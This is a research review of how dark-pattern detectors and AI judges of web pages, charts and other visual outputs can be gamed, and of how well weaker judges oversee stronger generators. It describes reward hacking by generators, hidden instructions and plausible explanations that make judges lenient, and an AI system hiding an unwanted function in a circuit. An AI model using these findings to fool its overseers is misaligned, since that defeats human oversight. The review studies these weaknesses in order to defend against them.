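The people and models that produced the pages in these audits and accuracy tests had no reason to avoid a detector. They would have one if its verdict decided which pages a platform accepts, or which of a model's outputs earn a reward. Gaming means getting a better verdict from a detector without making the interface less manipulative. It can happen in three ways:

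- A designer adapts a page to rules they know about.
- The content of a page sways the model that judges it.
- A developer trains a page generator on a judge's score, or publishes whichever draft scores best. The pages that come out on top may then be the ones the judge gets wrong, even if nobody intended this.

No published study appears to have tested a dark pattern detector against any of these. The available evidence concerns related failures, mainly in AI agents that fall for dark patterns and in image or slide generators trained with visual judges.

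### When the score improves but the page does not

AutoBot includes an audit for web developers that runs inside Lighthouse, a popular tool for checking website quality. Nayak and colleagues convert *n*, the number of dark patterns AutoBot finds on a page, into a score:

- 100 if *n* = 0
- 89 if *n* = 1
- 100 − 10*n* if *n* is 2 or more, with a minimum of 0

They chose 89 so that even one flag would show up as a failure.

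The hypothetical subscription page scores 80 if AutoBot flags the ticked insurance box and the pale "No thanks" link but not the telephone-only cancellation. The table shows how three changes would affect the score.

| Change to the page | Flags | Score | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 80 | None |
| Untick the box | 1 | 89 | Fewer people buy insurance by accident |
| Move the ticked box to a screen outside the audit | 1 | 89 | Probably little |
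| Let members cancel online | 2 | 80 | Members can leave easily |

Unticking the box raises the score by nine points, and so does moving it out of view, but offering online cancellation doesn't raise it at all. The score also gives a hidden yearly charge the same weight as a faint newsletter link, and flags beyond the tenth don't lower it further.

Even an honest developer may end up designing pages to raise their scores. AutoBot's most accurate version would still give about one in six pages without dark patterns a score of 89 or less because of false flags. To reach 100, the developer would have to change something harmless.

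Nayak and colleagues designed the audit for developers who want to improve their sites, and they cite research showing that many would fix dark patterns if someone pointed them out. The score is reasonable for that purpose. Fewer flags may not mean less manipulation, however, and this would matter more if a platform required a score of 90 or if shops displayed their scores to customers. Nayak and colleagues consider missed dark patterns more serious than false alarms because a miss can give users a false sense of security, and a displayed score of 100 would add to it.

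There is only indirect evidence that designers adapt to detectors. Cookie banners now use phrases that older detectors did not recognise, but their wording may have changed for other reasons. Soe and colleagues think dark patterns can be defined only so precisely, because a precisely defined pattern can also be abolished. A company that still wanted the same effect could then look for a design just outside the definition. Hausner and Gertz point out that a page element is rarely a dark pattern on its own, so a detector usually has to check several conditions together. Each added condition can reduce false alarms, but it also gives a designer another way to avoid a match.

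The method that generated most of the tasks in *DECEPTICON*, a benchmark of dark patterns for web agents, comes closest to an adaptive test. A language model adds a dark pattern to a test website, and an agent attempts a task there. The model then uses the result to write a version meant to be more effective. The researchers ran this loop only once to avoid tailoring the dark patterns to particular agents. The loop also targeted agents doing tasks, not detectors.

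Researchers could test this directly by showing designers a detector's verdicts and letting them revise their pages over several rounds. They would count how many pages passed, then check whether those pages still steered human visitors. Without that check, they couldn't tell whether a designer had fooled the detector or made the page fair.

An audit that follows the whole purchase and compares the interaction trace with the DOM and the screenshots could find the insurance box on its new screen. Unpredictable visits would make it harder for a company to prepare a clean version for inspectors. Mathur and colleagues' repeated checks of countdown timers show that repeat visits are useful. But sites can block automated visitors, so unannounced audits may need human testers or a regulator with legal authority to make covert visits.

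### Pages that influence the models reading them

A judge receives the same words and images that a page uses to persuade visitors, so they might influence the judge's verdict too. Researchers have mainly measured this kind of influence on agents that carry out tasks for a user.

*DECEPTICON* has 700 such tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on archived copies of real ones. In each, a dark pattern works against the user's wishes, for example by adding a vase to an order for flowers. On the generated sites, dark patterns steered four agents with the same basic software in 71% to 79% of attempts. For two agents with other software, the rates were 68% (using Claude Sonnet 4) and 60% (using OpenAI's o3). Dark patterns steered people, whom the researchers hadn't told about them, in 31% of attempts. When the researchers removed the dark patterns, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the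 tasks, so the tasks themselves were not too hard.

The gap between agents and people depended on the type of dark pattern. Obstruction steered the four similar agents in 97% of attempts on average and people in 44%. Claims about other customers' behaviour steered the agents in 90% and people in 18%. Sneaking, which includes pre-selected extras, steered people slightly more often (55%) than the o3 agent (50%).

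A page's content can enter a model's reasoning. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to buy the best air fryer on a site where a pop-up urged visitors to buy one product before it sold out. With a small reasoning budget, the model dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and chose a different product. With a much larger budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a clue to a worthwhile product and bought the promoted one. A judge that reasons at length about a page could make a similar mistake, but this experiment didn't test judges.

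Nayak and colleagues provide some evidence that irrelevant content can affect a detector. AutoBot flagged a harmless passage on Wikipedia as trick wording because it contained words about money. A designer trying to get a dark pattern past the detector would want the opposite error, but the example shows that vocabulary alone can change a verdict. A page could also contain text addressed to the model. Earlier research cited in *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that agents are susceptible to instructions hidden in fine print. No one has tested whether such text would also mislead a dark pattern judge.

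*When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses a method that researchers could adapt to test whether detectors can be gamed. Each of its tasks has a clean version and a misleading one that differ only in the chart, with the same available actions and scoring. Researchers could similarly add reassuring text to a manipulative page without changing the choices it offers users. If a detector then rated the page as less manipulative, the text would have influenced its verdict.

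### Whether larger models are easier to steer

*DECEPTICON* also reports that dark patterns work better on larger models. The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, measured in billions of parameters. The last column of the table divides the share of tasks in which the dark pattern worked by the share the agent completed. (An agent can do both, for instance by buying the flowers and the vase.)

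| Parameters | Tasks completed | Dark pattern worked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 11.7% | 43.8% | 3.7 |
| 7 billion | 11.5% | 58.8% | 5.1 |
| 32 billion | 23.2% | 72.6% | 3.1 |
| 72 billion | 38.6% | 73.7% | 1.9 |

The dark patterns worked more often on larger models, but those models also completed more tasks. A weak agent may fail a task before it reaches the dark pattern, which makes it look resistant. Per completed task, the largest model fell for fewer dark patterns than the smallest.

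The more recent *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It tested three agents on 200 tasks. Dark patterns deceived the two weaker agents in only 2% and 4% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for the strongest. But the weaker agents completed fewer than 10% of the tasks, and most of their failures had nothing to do with deception. Among tasks that ended in either success or deception, the deception rates were much closer, at 24% and 30% for the weaker agents and 35% for the strongest. The weaker agents' rates are based on only 17 and 27 tasks.

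Results for more advanced models are mixed. In *DECEPTICON*, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens increased the rate at which it fell for dark patterns from 38.5% to 71.2%. More reasoning made little difference to o3, whose rate stayed between 67% and 70%. GPT-5 fell for slightly fewer dark patterns than the older GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues cite another benchmark, TrickyArena, in which stronger agents were more susceptible. There is good evidence that greater capability didn't protect these agents, but weaker evidence that it made them easier to deceive.

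SusBench gives a more favourable picture of agents. Guo and colleagues used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live websites, then gave 313 tasks to five agents and a sample of those tasks to 29 people. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns and the agents between 62.4% and 68.3%, with no statistically significant difference. Most participants assumed that the dark patterns were part of the websites. The researchers excluded tasks in which an agent never responded to the dark pattern, so weak agents could not raise their avoidance rates by getting lost before they reached it.

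Humans had nearly the same results in both benchmarks, but agents were steered about twice as often in *DECEPTICON* as in SusBench. This is partly because SusBench has no category for obstruction. The benchmarks also seem to present false popularity differently. Agents resisted it at least 92% of the time in SusBench, where the published example promotes a free trial unrelated to the task. In a task such as buying the best air fryer, popularity looks like relevant evidence. Agents may be good at refusing irrelevant offers but bad at discounting false evidence about a choice they have to make.

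SusBench did not compare different sizes of the same model, so it can't confirm or refute the finding about size. Its GPT-5 agent had the highest avoidance rate, but the differences were small. A better test would repeat the Qwen experiment with 2026 models and record whether each agent reached the dark pattern.

SusBench also shows the value of comparing the DOM with the screenshot. Agents that received both avoided at least 93% of pop-up advertisements, compared with 66% for agents that received only screenshots, probably because the code revealed faint close buttons. Screenshot-only agents did better on disguised advertisements, avoiding 84% compared with 45% to 69% for agents that received both. The software that marked buttons for the latter agents sometimes left out the small "Advertisement" label above them. A designer who hid something in the DOM or the screenshot could therefore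 reveal it in the other.

### Why a correct warning may not protect an agent

A judge fails if it doesn't recognise a dark pattern, whereas an agent can recognise one and still fail by doing what it promotes. In one *DECEPTICON* task, the agent had to answer whether the user opposed not allowing a site to share personal data. It identified the double negative as deceptive, but still worked out the wrong answer and allowed the sharing.

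Detectors often miss buttons of unequal prominence, yet the agents in SusBench avoided this dark pattern at least 95% of the time. An agent with clear instructions can press the correct button without noticing that the other one is brighter.

*DECEPTICON* tested detection and protection separately. Its detectors caught the dark pattern in 63% to 73% of tasks. To test protection, the researchers simulated a perfect detector by always giving the agent the right warning for the type of dark pattern it faced. These warnings cut an average of 29 percentage points from the rate at which dark patterns steered the agent, but the patterns still worked in 39% to 50% of tasks. Just describing common dark patterns in the agent's instructions lowered the rate by 12 points.

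The remaining failures can't be due to a missing warning. However, the warnings described a type of dark pattern without pointing to the element on the page, so an agent may still have overlooked it. A real detector would also miss some cases. With GPT-5 as both agent and detector, the dark pattern would work in about

0.69 × 39.4% + 0.31 × 70.8% ≈ 49%

of tasks, assuming that missed dark patterns work as often as they do without any defence.

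People show a similar gap in conversations with AI systems. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), participants flagged an assistant's attempts to seem human in 14% of cases, more often than any other manipulative tactic in the study, but still went along with them 73% of the time.

A stronger defence is to block the harmful action. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to check each click an agent proposes and allow only those it considers legitimate. In training, the model was penalised much more for approving a deceptive click than for blocking a legitimate one. For the strongest of their agents, the best version of this check reduced deception from 23.5% to 1.5% of tasks and raised task completion from 43.5% to 58%, partly because it also caught ordinary mistakes. The researchers chose realistic dark patterns over the most adversarial ones, and designers had no chance to adapt to the check.

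The same distinction applies to detectors built for people. A browser extension warns users, who may ignore the warning, while a platform that rejects a page prevents the harm. But rejection makes false alarms more harmful and gives designers a stronger reason to game the detector.

### Training and selecting on a judge's score

Developers already train page generators with visual judges. *ReLook* (2025) describes a system that rewards web code based on a vision-language model's scores for screenshots, and gives no reward if the page fails to display. *WebGen-R1* (2026) combines rewards for structure, function and appearance. *CommerceVibe* (2026) trains a model that produces shopping graphics, using a judge that scores them on six criteria, including visual appeal, marketing relevance and commercial usability. None of the six criteria concerns whether customers can easily refuse an offer.

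*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect measure in a way that worsens results on the real goal. Visual rewards are vulnerable because each covers only part of what people want. Some automated judges also score visual outputs more leniently than people do. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a judge penalised unreadable text and misaligned layouts less than people did. In *CogEvol* (2026), the reward for educational web pages averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's ratings averaged 0.25. A generator could raise its score by making errors that such a judge penalises too little.

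In the closest measured case, *AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a language model on GPT-5-mini's scores for its slides and another on rules that measured page shape, empty space, overlapping elements and balance. GPT-5-mini, the stronger GPT-5.2 and people then rated the slides.

| Version of the generator | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.654 | 3.988 | 3.314 |
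| Trained on GPT-5-mini's scores | 4.754 | 4.033 | 3.354 |
| Trained on rules | 4.729 | 4.042 | 3.435 |

GPT-5-mini preferred the version trained on its own scores, while GPT-5.2 and people preferred the one trained on rules, though both models' preferences were very slight. Training on GPT-5-mini's scores raised its rating of the slides by 0.100 and people's rating by 0.040, so GPT-5-mini exaggerated a small improvement rather than hiding a decline.

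The generator also exploited the rules. It sometimes cut off overflowing content instead of shortening it, and used textured backgrounds that the software counted as content. Pan and colleagues could identify these tricks and correct the software. They argue that a judge's mistakes are harder to trace because nobody knows exactly what its score depends on.

Other visual tasks show clearer failures. In *Visual-ERM* (2026), models learned to write code that reproduces a chart, and two automatic rewards rose quickly, but the charts did not improve. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes image generators whose scores rise while people judge their pictures to be worse.

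A generator can benefit from a detector's mistakes without any training. Suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulative pages, and a developer generates 16 manipulative versions of one page and publishes any that passes. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Real errors are likely to be correlated, which would lower this figure, but choosing among many versions would still favour pages that the detector wrongly passes.

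*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured a similar effect with images. A vision-language model chose the best of 16 images for each of 398 prompts. People found 70.4% of the choices correct, but a second vision-language model, acting as judge, passed 77.1%. It passed 34.7% of the wrong choices, compared with 18.8% of the wrong images from a specially trained generator. The two sets of images came from different generators, which could explain part of the difference. But two more vision-language judges, one from another model family and one four times as large, also passed the wrong choices.

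A held-out judge, meaning one that played no part in training or selection, may need to be a different kind of system, not just another model. When Bhatnagar required both the vision-language judge and a separate object detector to approve an image, the share of wrong choices that passed fell from 34.7% to 11.0%, but the share of correct choices rejected rose from 5% to 22%.

The equivalent for web pages would combine a visual judge with checks of the DOM and the page's behavior. *WebUIProof* (2026) describes such a reward, which adds code measures, a visual score and the success rate of an agent that clicks through the page. But in a sum, a high visual score can offset poor results elsewhere. Requiring a page to pass each check separately would avoid this. The agent would also have to test whether people can refuse or cancel, since a page can work perfectly and still be manipulative.

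None of these studies measured dark patterns, but their results make it likely that a generator trained to pass a dark pattern detector would learn to produce some of the patterns the detector misses, especially if the developer also rewarded the generator for sales. The size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by training a generator on one detector's score and having people and a different kind of detector examine the pages as training progressed.

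### Measuring what people choose

These defences still depend on someone's description of a dark pattern. A more direct check is to compare what visitors choose on the subscription page with what they choose on a neutral version, then ask buyers whether they meant to buy the insurance. Moving the ticked box to another screen wouldn't improve the result if people still bought the insurance by accident.

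Such studies are slow, and exposing people to manipulation can harm them. Guo and colleagues suggest testing with agents first and then confirming the results with people. Their overall results support this for people like their participants, who were mostly young and well educated and often shopped online. But agents matched people less closely on some types of dark pattern. People avoided 44% of pre-selected options, for example, while one agent avoided only 13%, although none of the differences for individual types was statistically significant. In *DECEPTICON*, agents were much easier to steer than people, so testing with agents could exaggerate the harm to people.

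Designers who know that a platform tests pages with agents might try to make pages that steer people but not agents. Nobody appears to have tested how easy this would be. Companies could also skew a study with real visitors by choosing experienced participants or a "neutral" version that is itself slightly manipulative, so someone independent should choose the participants and the neutral version.

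## How far the lessons carry to other nonverbal AI outputs

Treating the results on dark pattern detectors as a guide to overseeing nonverbal AI outputs in general requires four premises:

1. Other nonverbal outputs can also do harm through the way their parts are arranged.
2. Results on human-made designs predict results on AI-made ones.
3. A judge that is weaker or cheaper than the AI system producing the output can still supervise it.
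4. Human labels are a good enough standard for scoring that judge.

The argument needs all four, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Misleading charts as a comparison case

A manipulative page steers a choice, while a misleading chart gives readers a false idea of a quantity. Both might be called "harm through arrangement", but they could be unrelated problems that need separate detectors. Charts are a good test of this objection because researchers have measured how well vision-language models detect misleading ones.

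If a bar chart compares sales of 100 and 115 on a vertical axis that starts at 90 instead of zero, the second bar is 2.5 times as tall as the first, although the value is only 15% higher. This truncated axis resembles a false hierarchy of buttons. Every word and number is accurate, and the distortion comes from the relative size of two elements. A careful reader can work out the true difference from the axis labels, just as a careful customer can find the pale "No thanks" link on the subscription page.

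A program can check a chart against its data, for example by calculating that one bar should be 1.15 times as tall as another. But no data determines the right size for a "No thanks" button, so someone has to decide how much less prominent than "Continue" it may be.

*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,604 real charts, 69% of them misleading, with labels for 12 types of fault. OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1 score of the general-purpose models. It flagged 90% of the misleading charts, and 87% of its flags were correct. It named exactly the right fault or faults in only 59% of the misleading charts. When another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, drew boxes around the faults, the overlap with boxes drawn by people was 13%.

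The results for dark patterns are similar. DPGuard was much worse at naming the type of dark pattern than at detecting one, and AidUI's boxes overlapped with human ones by 16%. The base rate matters for charts too. The published scores imply that o3 flagged about 31% of the honest charts, so if only 10% of charts were misleading, about 24% of its flags would be correct. The test may also have been fairly easy, because the honest charts came from an online forum for attractive charts and many of the misleading ones came from sites that collect bad charts.

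Access to the data makes a large difference. Tonglet and colleagues also wrote a program that applies fixed rules to a chart's axis data, such as the value and position of each tick mark. On charts the researchers had generated, the program had the true axis data, and 99.7% of its flags were correct. It found only 52% of the misleading charts, largely because its rules cover six of the 12 faults. For real charts, another model first had to read the axes from the image, and precision fell to 63%, slightly worse than flagging charts at random.

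An AI system that draws a chart usually has the data, so an overseer can demand the data along with the image. This should make AI-made charts easier to check than charts found online or most dark patterns. Comparing the chart with the data wouldn't expose the omission of inconvenient years, because the bars would match the data supplied.

A misleading chart can also mislead the judge. In *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) made 800 pairs of charts, each pair containing an honest and a misleading version of the same data. Without mentioning deception, they asked ten models a question about each chart, such as how large the difference between two bars was, and gave them seven ordered answers to choose from. They then calculated how many steps further from the correct answer a model's choice was, on average, when it saw the misleading version.

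| Model | Truncated axis | Inverted axis | All eight kinds of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 1.97 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 2.09 | 0.64 |

The truncated axis hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro but shifted the other two models' answers. Only the design changed within each pair, so it must have caused the extra errors. The first premise therefore holds for charts, although an overseer who has the data has a remedy that isn't available for the subscription page.

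### From human-made designs to AI-made ones

Research on charts also suggests that accuracy may not carry over from one kind of producer to another. Tonglet and colleagues trained classifiers on their generated charts. The best one identified the right fault in 69.5% of new misleading charts from the same generator, but in only 12.3% of real ones. On real charts, it told misleading from honest ones with 73% accuracy, but flagging every chart as misleading would have achieved 69%.

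This was a move from software-made charts to mostly human-made ones, and the reverse could be easier or harder. General-purpose models, which the researchers had not trained on either collection, also scored differently on the two. GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.80 on the real charts and 0.63 on the generated ones, where long axes with many tick marks caused many of its errors. So even when a model has had no special training, its score on one source poorly predicts its score on another.

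In *FullFront* (2025), five people compared AI-generated pages with the real pages the models had tried to reproduce. The generated pages tended to be cleaner and more minimal than the real ones, which often contained more information. A detector might find a pale link more easily on a sparse page, but it might also be less likely to treat the link as suspicious if pale text is part of the page's style.

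The premise has something in its favour. Most of the dark patterns that annotators found in AI-written shop components fit existing taxonomies, so detectors wouldn't face entirely new tricks. (Annotators who work from a list will mainly find what is on it, however.)

Studies of how well models judge AI-written web pages provide more direct evidence, though the models judge quality rather than manipulation. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had experts compare 654 pairs of AI-written pages and choose a winner or declare a tie. Models then did the same using screenshots, code or both. The table shows how often each model agreed with the experts.

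| Judge | Screenshots | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

People reached 84.6% agreement. Adding screenshots to the code raised GPT-4.1's agreement by less than one percentage point. Code is useful for judging whether a page works, but a judge that gets so little from the image may overlook problems that are obvious only on the screen. In *WebMMU* (2025), people agreed with an automated judge on 89% of answers to questions about websites. But when a judge scored pages that models had built from mock-ups, its scores correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.39 for layout and 0.33 for spacing.

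*PerceptUI* (2026) reports low agreement on the *WebDevJudge* pairs for every judge that received only images, and suggests that some preferences depend on interactions that a static image doesn't show. A page's appearance may also change with the browser or device. *Does It Render Everywhere?* (2026) found cross-browser or cross-device compatibility faults in 139 of 203 AI-generated pages (68%). A "No thanks" link could therefore be visible on a laptop but missing on a phone without anyone intending it.

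Li, Zheng and colleagues also tested, on 502 cases, whether judges can tell if a task is possible on a page. GPT-4.1 read the code and recognised 90% of the possible tasks, but 28% of the tasks it called possible were not. For an agent that operated the page, that error rate was 18%, but it recognised only 70% of the possible tasks because it sometimes failed to complete them. If the task were cancelling a membership, GPT-4.1 might accept a cancel button that does nothing, while the agent might report obstruction on a page where people can cancel easily.

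More recent methods agree with people more often. *WebCraftBench* (2026) scores web applications by testing them as software, and its scores matched human preferences on 168 of 197 pairs (85.3%). That is close to the human agreement rate in *WebDevJudge*, but the pairs were different, and additional annotators had reviewed and corrected the votes. Most of the disagreements involved applications with similar scores.

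The even higher figure of 94.4% in *ArtifactsBench* (2025) measures how closely the benchmark's ranking of whole models matches a ranking from human votes. This is a much easier test than judging single pages, because errors on single pages can cancel out in a ranking. An overseer deciding whether to block a page needs the figure for individual pages. *FigmaEval* (2026) measures agreement on rankings and on individual pairs separately, using current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges.

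These results suggest that detectors will have the same weaknesses on AI-made pages, especially in judging layout, but we can't assume their scores will be the same. A direct test would put matching dark patterns into human-made and AI-made pages and run the same detectors on both.

### Whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger producer

Tests of dark pattern detectors provide little evidence about this premise, because they rarely involved an AI producer that could have been stronger than the judge. Small judge models also did worst where layout mattered most. For example, AutoBot's smallest model could barely identify nudges.

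But checking a design may take less ability than producing it, and a small model can specialise. *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a model with about 4 billion parameters that answered 80% of questions about app screenshots correctly, compared with 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more general model. The researchers who built the small model also created the questions, which may have given it an advantage. *MJ1* (2026) attributes poor visual judging to the way models process visual evidence rather than to their size. If that is right, a better procedure could help a small judge more than extra parameters would.

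Debate is a more direct attempt to let a weak judge supervise stronger models. In the experiment by Adhikari and Lapata, a text-only judge received the debaters' descriptions of the image and two rounds of arguments. The judge was weaker in that it could not see, but it had 32 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for each debater. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a small model can supervise a large one.

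The debates covered only questions the two debaters disagreed on. The strongest debater, Qwen2.5-VL, was right on 55.0% of its disputed questions alone. The judge was right on 60.5% after a debate, and on 59.9% after questioning one model at a time. The gain was much larger for the weakest debater, from 30.7% to 59.3%. The researchers also used the judge's reasoning to train one debater, whose average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 63.2% to 67.5%.

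Starting from disagreements is efficient but would be risky for dark patterns. If both debaters overlooked the ticked insurance box, they would agree that the page was fair and there would be no debate. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge another risk, that an eloquent model with a false description of the image can mislead the judge. They suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

Misleading text can still mislead a judge that sees the image. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 judge models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, sometimes with an explanation supporting the answer. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average without an explanation, but only 29.7% with an ordinary, plausible one. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect.

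The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. An overseer who tracked only accuracy could miss that the judges had become more lenient. Some stronger models resisted this effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they came with explanations. Telling judges to be cautious or having them solve the question first gave limited and inconsistent protection.

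The experiment suggests that a page generator's account of its own design could make a judge more lenient. A model might explain that the pale link "keeps the page uncluttered", which is plausible and may be true. An overseer who still wants to check the account for clues about hidden behaviour could run the judge with and without it and have a person examine any page where the verdict changes.

Critiques are another option. *VIS-Shepherd* (2025) develops a critic for AI-generated charts. People compared its feedback with that of other models on whether it identified serious defects and whether it recognised charts that had none. The second criterion would penalise a judge that, like DeceptiLens, flags too readily.

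In weak-to-strong supervision, a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. Li, Erfani and Feng (2025) used it to classify real images in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, and improved on strong baseline methods by 3.67%. But a model can learn to recognise what a picture contains without learning whether its layout would mislead anyone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a more general reason for caution. It cites an earlier study of four kinds of game, including debate and hiding flaws in code, in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but its success rate also fell.

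These experiments show that a judge can benefit from text about images, and that small specialist models can do well on narrow visual questions. None of them had a weak judge supervise a stronger model's manipulative layouts. The third premise has the least direct support of the four.

### Whether human labels are a good enough standard

People often disagree about designs. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), participants chose between pairs of AI-generated interfaces, and any two participants agreed only weakly, with an average kappa of 0.25. Much of the disagreement may come from vague questions. In the study by Li, Zheng and colleagues, two experts agreed on 65% of page comparisons without written criteria, and on 92% of a smaller sample with a checklist of yes-or-no tests for each page. Much of that difference came from disagreement about when two pages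 were equally good. When both experts chose a winner, they agreed 91.3% of the time without the checklist and 95.5% with it.

A checklist can help automated judges too. In *WebVR* (2026), models judged web pages that other models had recreated from videos. Judges given the code and video agreed with design experts 64.0% of the time without a checklist and 86.7% of the time with one. In *WebDevJudge*, however, a checklist helped little when judges compared two pages directly.

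Better agreement doesn't guarantee that the checklist covers the right things. If it omits pre-ticked boxes, two experts and an automated judge could agree perfectly and all miss them. A judge trained on people's preferences could also learn to favour dark patterns. The people in *FullFront* seemed to like clean, minimal pages, and shrinking "No thanks" to a faint link makes a page look cleaner. People who label outputs for manipulation therefore need to answer a separate question about whether users can easily refuse.

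People also need enough evidence to answer that question. Annotators for *WebCoder* (2026) compared web applications from screenshots, while the automated judge they were checking had operated the applications. The annotators and the judge disagreed mostly about interactions, such as whether a filter narrowed a list correctly. The judge had better evidence on these points because nobody can confirm them from a screenshot.

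People couldn't judge some outputs unaided, however much evidence they had. AI assistance is the usual proposal, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) found in two studies that structured assistance gave human judges no overall advantage over simply consulting the model. Although those studies don't concern layouts, they suggest that human labels won't automatically improve when a model helps produce them.

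Human labels are therefore good enough for narrow questions that people can check, such as whether a box starts out ticked. They are weaker for overall preferences, and there is little evidence on how well they work for outputs that are too difficult for experts to judge. For charts, the underlying data can replace human labels on many questions. Mahbub and colleagues calculated every correct answer from the table behind the chart, so they didn't need anyone's opinion of the design.

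### What an overseer could borrow

Four techniques from dark pattern detection could be useful for other outputs, even if the accuracy figures don't transfer.

One lesson is to describe the output in a structured form before judging it, as AutoBot does with its element map. Mahbub and colleagues tested this on charts by asking models to write down each chart's data, axes and scales before answering questions using the description and the image. Misleading designs then caused less error in eight of the ten models. The error score fell from 0.099 to 0.024 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.502 to 0.255 for GPT-4o.

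It rose slightly for two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smallest Qwen. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes copied a value incorrectly, and sometimes noted that an axis was inverted but still answered from the visual impression. An overseer should therefore check the description and the verdict separately. If the producer supplies the data or code, software can check much of the description.

Another technique is to tie each verdict to a location. A reviewer can assess "the link at the lower right is much paler than the button above it" in seconds, but might have to search the whole page to assess "this page is manipulative". Locations also help with repairs. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) describes a judge of generated images whose structured output lets an image generator correct particular regions. *Building More Accountable Multi-Modal LLMs Through Spatially-Informed Visual Reasoning*, by Wu,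 Chen and colleagues, brings locations into debates between multimodal models, although its aim is to reduce false descriptions rather than to help a weaker supervisor.

The low overlap scores for charts and app screens suggest that models may be bad at locating the right element, so a box around the wrong one should count as an error even if the verdict is right. Small, specific questions make such errors easier to find. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) breaks the description of an image into separate facts and tests whether models get all the important ones right. The 25 models were much better at recognising individual facts than at getting every fact in a set right, and they had persistent trouble with dense images such as interfaces. Comparing two buttons requires getting several facts right at once, including the size and colour of each.

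Traces matter for any output that changes as people use it. For a web application, the trace would record each action and its result, ideally on a phone as well as a laptop. For an interactive chart, it could show whether the default view hides a trend that appears when the user changes the date range. The judge for *WebCoder* similarly checks each requirement on the running application.

The last lesson is to report coverage separately from accuracy. Coverage includes which faults the detector looks for and how many outputs it examined. For example, the rule-based program for charts had an F1 of 0.69 on generated charts, close to o3's 0.67. Nearly all of its flags were correct, but its rules left out half the fault types. The F1 score alone doesn't show this. An overseer who knew it could act on the program's flags and use another method for the remaining faults.

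### Outputs with physical or formal tests

Some nonverbal outputs should be checked by measurement rather than by asking a model whether they look right. Engineers check a chip layout with software that compares the widths and gaps of its wires with the factory's rules, and the resulting circuit with the intended one. A simulator or sensors can measure a robot's speed, force and distance from obstacles. These tests have errors too, especially when a simulator differs from the real world, but they don't depend on experts agreeing about an image.

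When such a test exists, a visual judge can be much worse than the test. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, had a language model produce dense academic figures and used a vision-language model to judge screenshots of them. It rated 14 of 15 "perfect". Software that measured the position of every element found only three free of layout faults. Some content had run off the edge of the frame, so it wasn't in the screenshot, and other elements overlapped by too little for the judge to detect.

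Revising figures, slides, web pages and animations in response to measured faults removed between 40% and 74% of those faults. The same measurements were used to guide the revisions, select the best version and score it, so some improvement was built into the method. Advice from a model that read screenshots made slide layouts worse.

Li and Shi conclude that feedback helps only with faults the instrument can observe. Their software can detect overlapping text on the subscription page, but it can't determine whether the pale link is unfair or telephone cancellation is too burdensome. Overseeing a single output can therefore require both measurement, for properties with a clear specification, and judgment, for effects on people.

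Robots and chips can also need both. A care robot could stay within every limit on speed and force while standing so close that a patient feels pressured to agree to something. This resembles a dark pattern, and a collision test won't detect it. Similarly, an AI system could design a circuit with an unwanted function, and the chip layout could still match that circuit exactly. Comparing the layout with the circuit wouldn't reveal the function, and a judge looking at a picture of the layout wouldn't find it either, so the overseer would have to examine the circuit's design.
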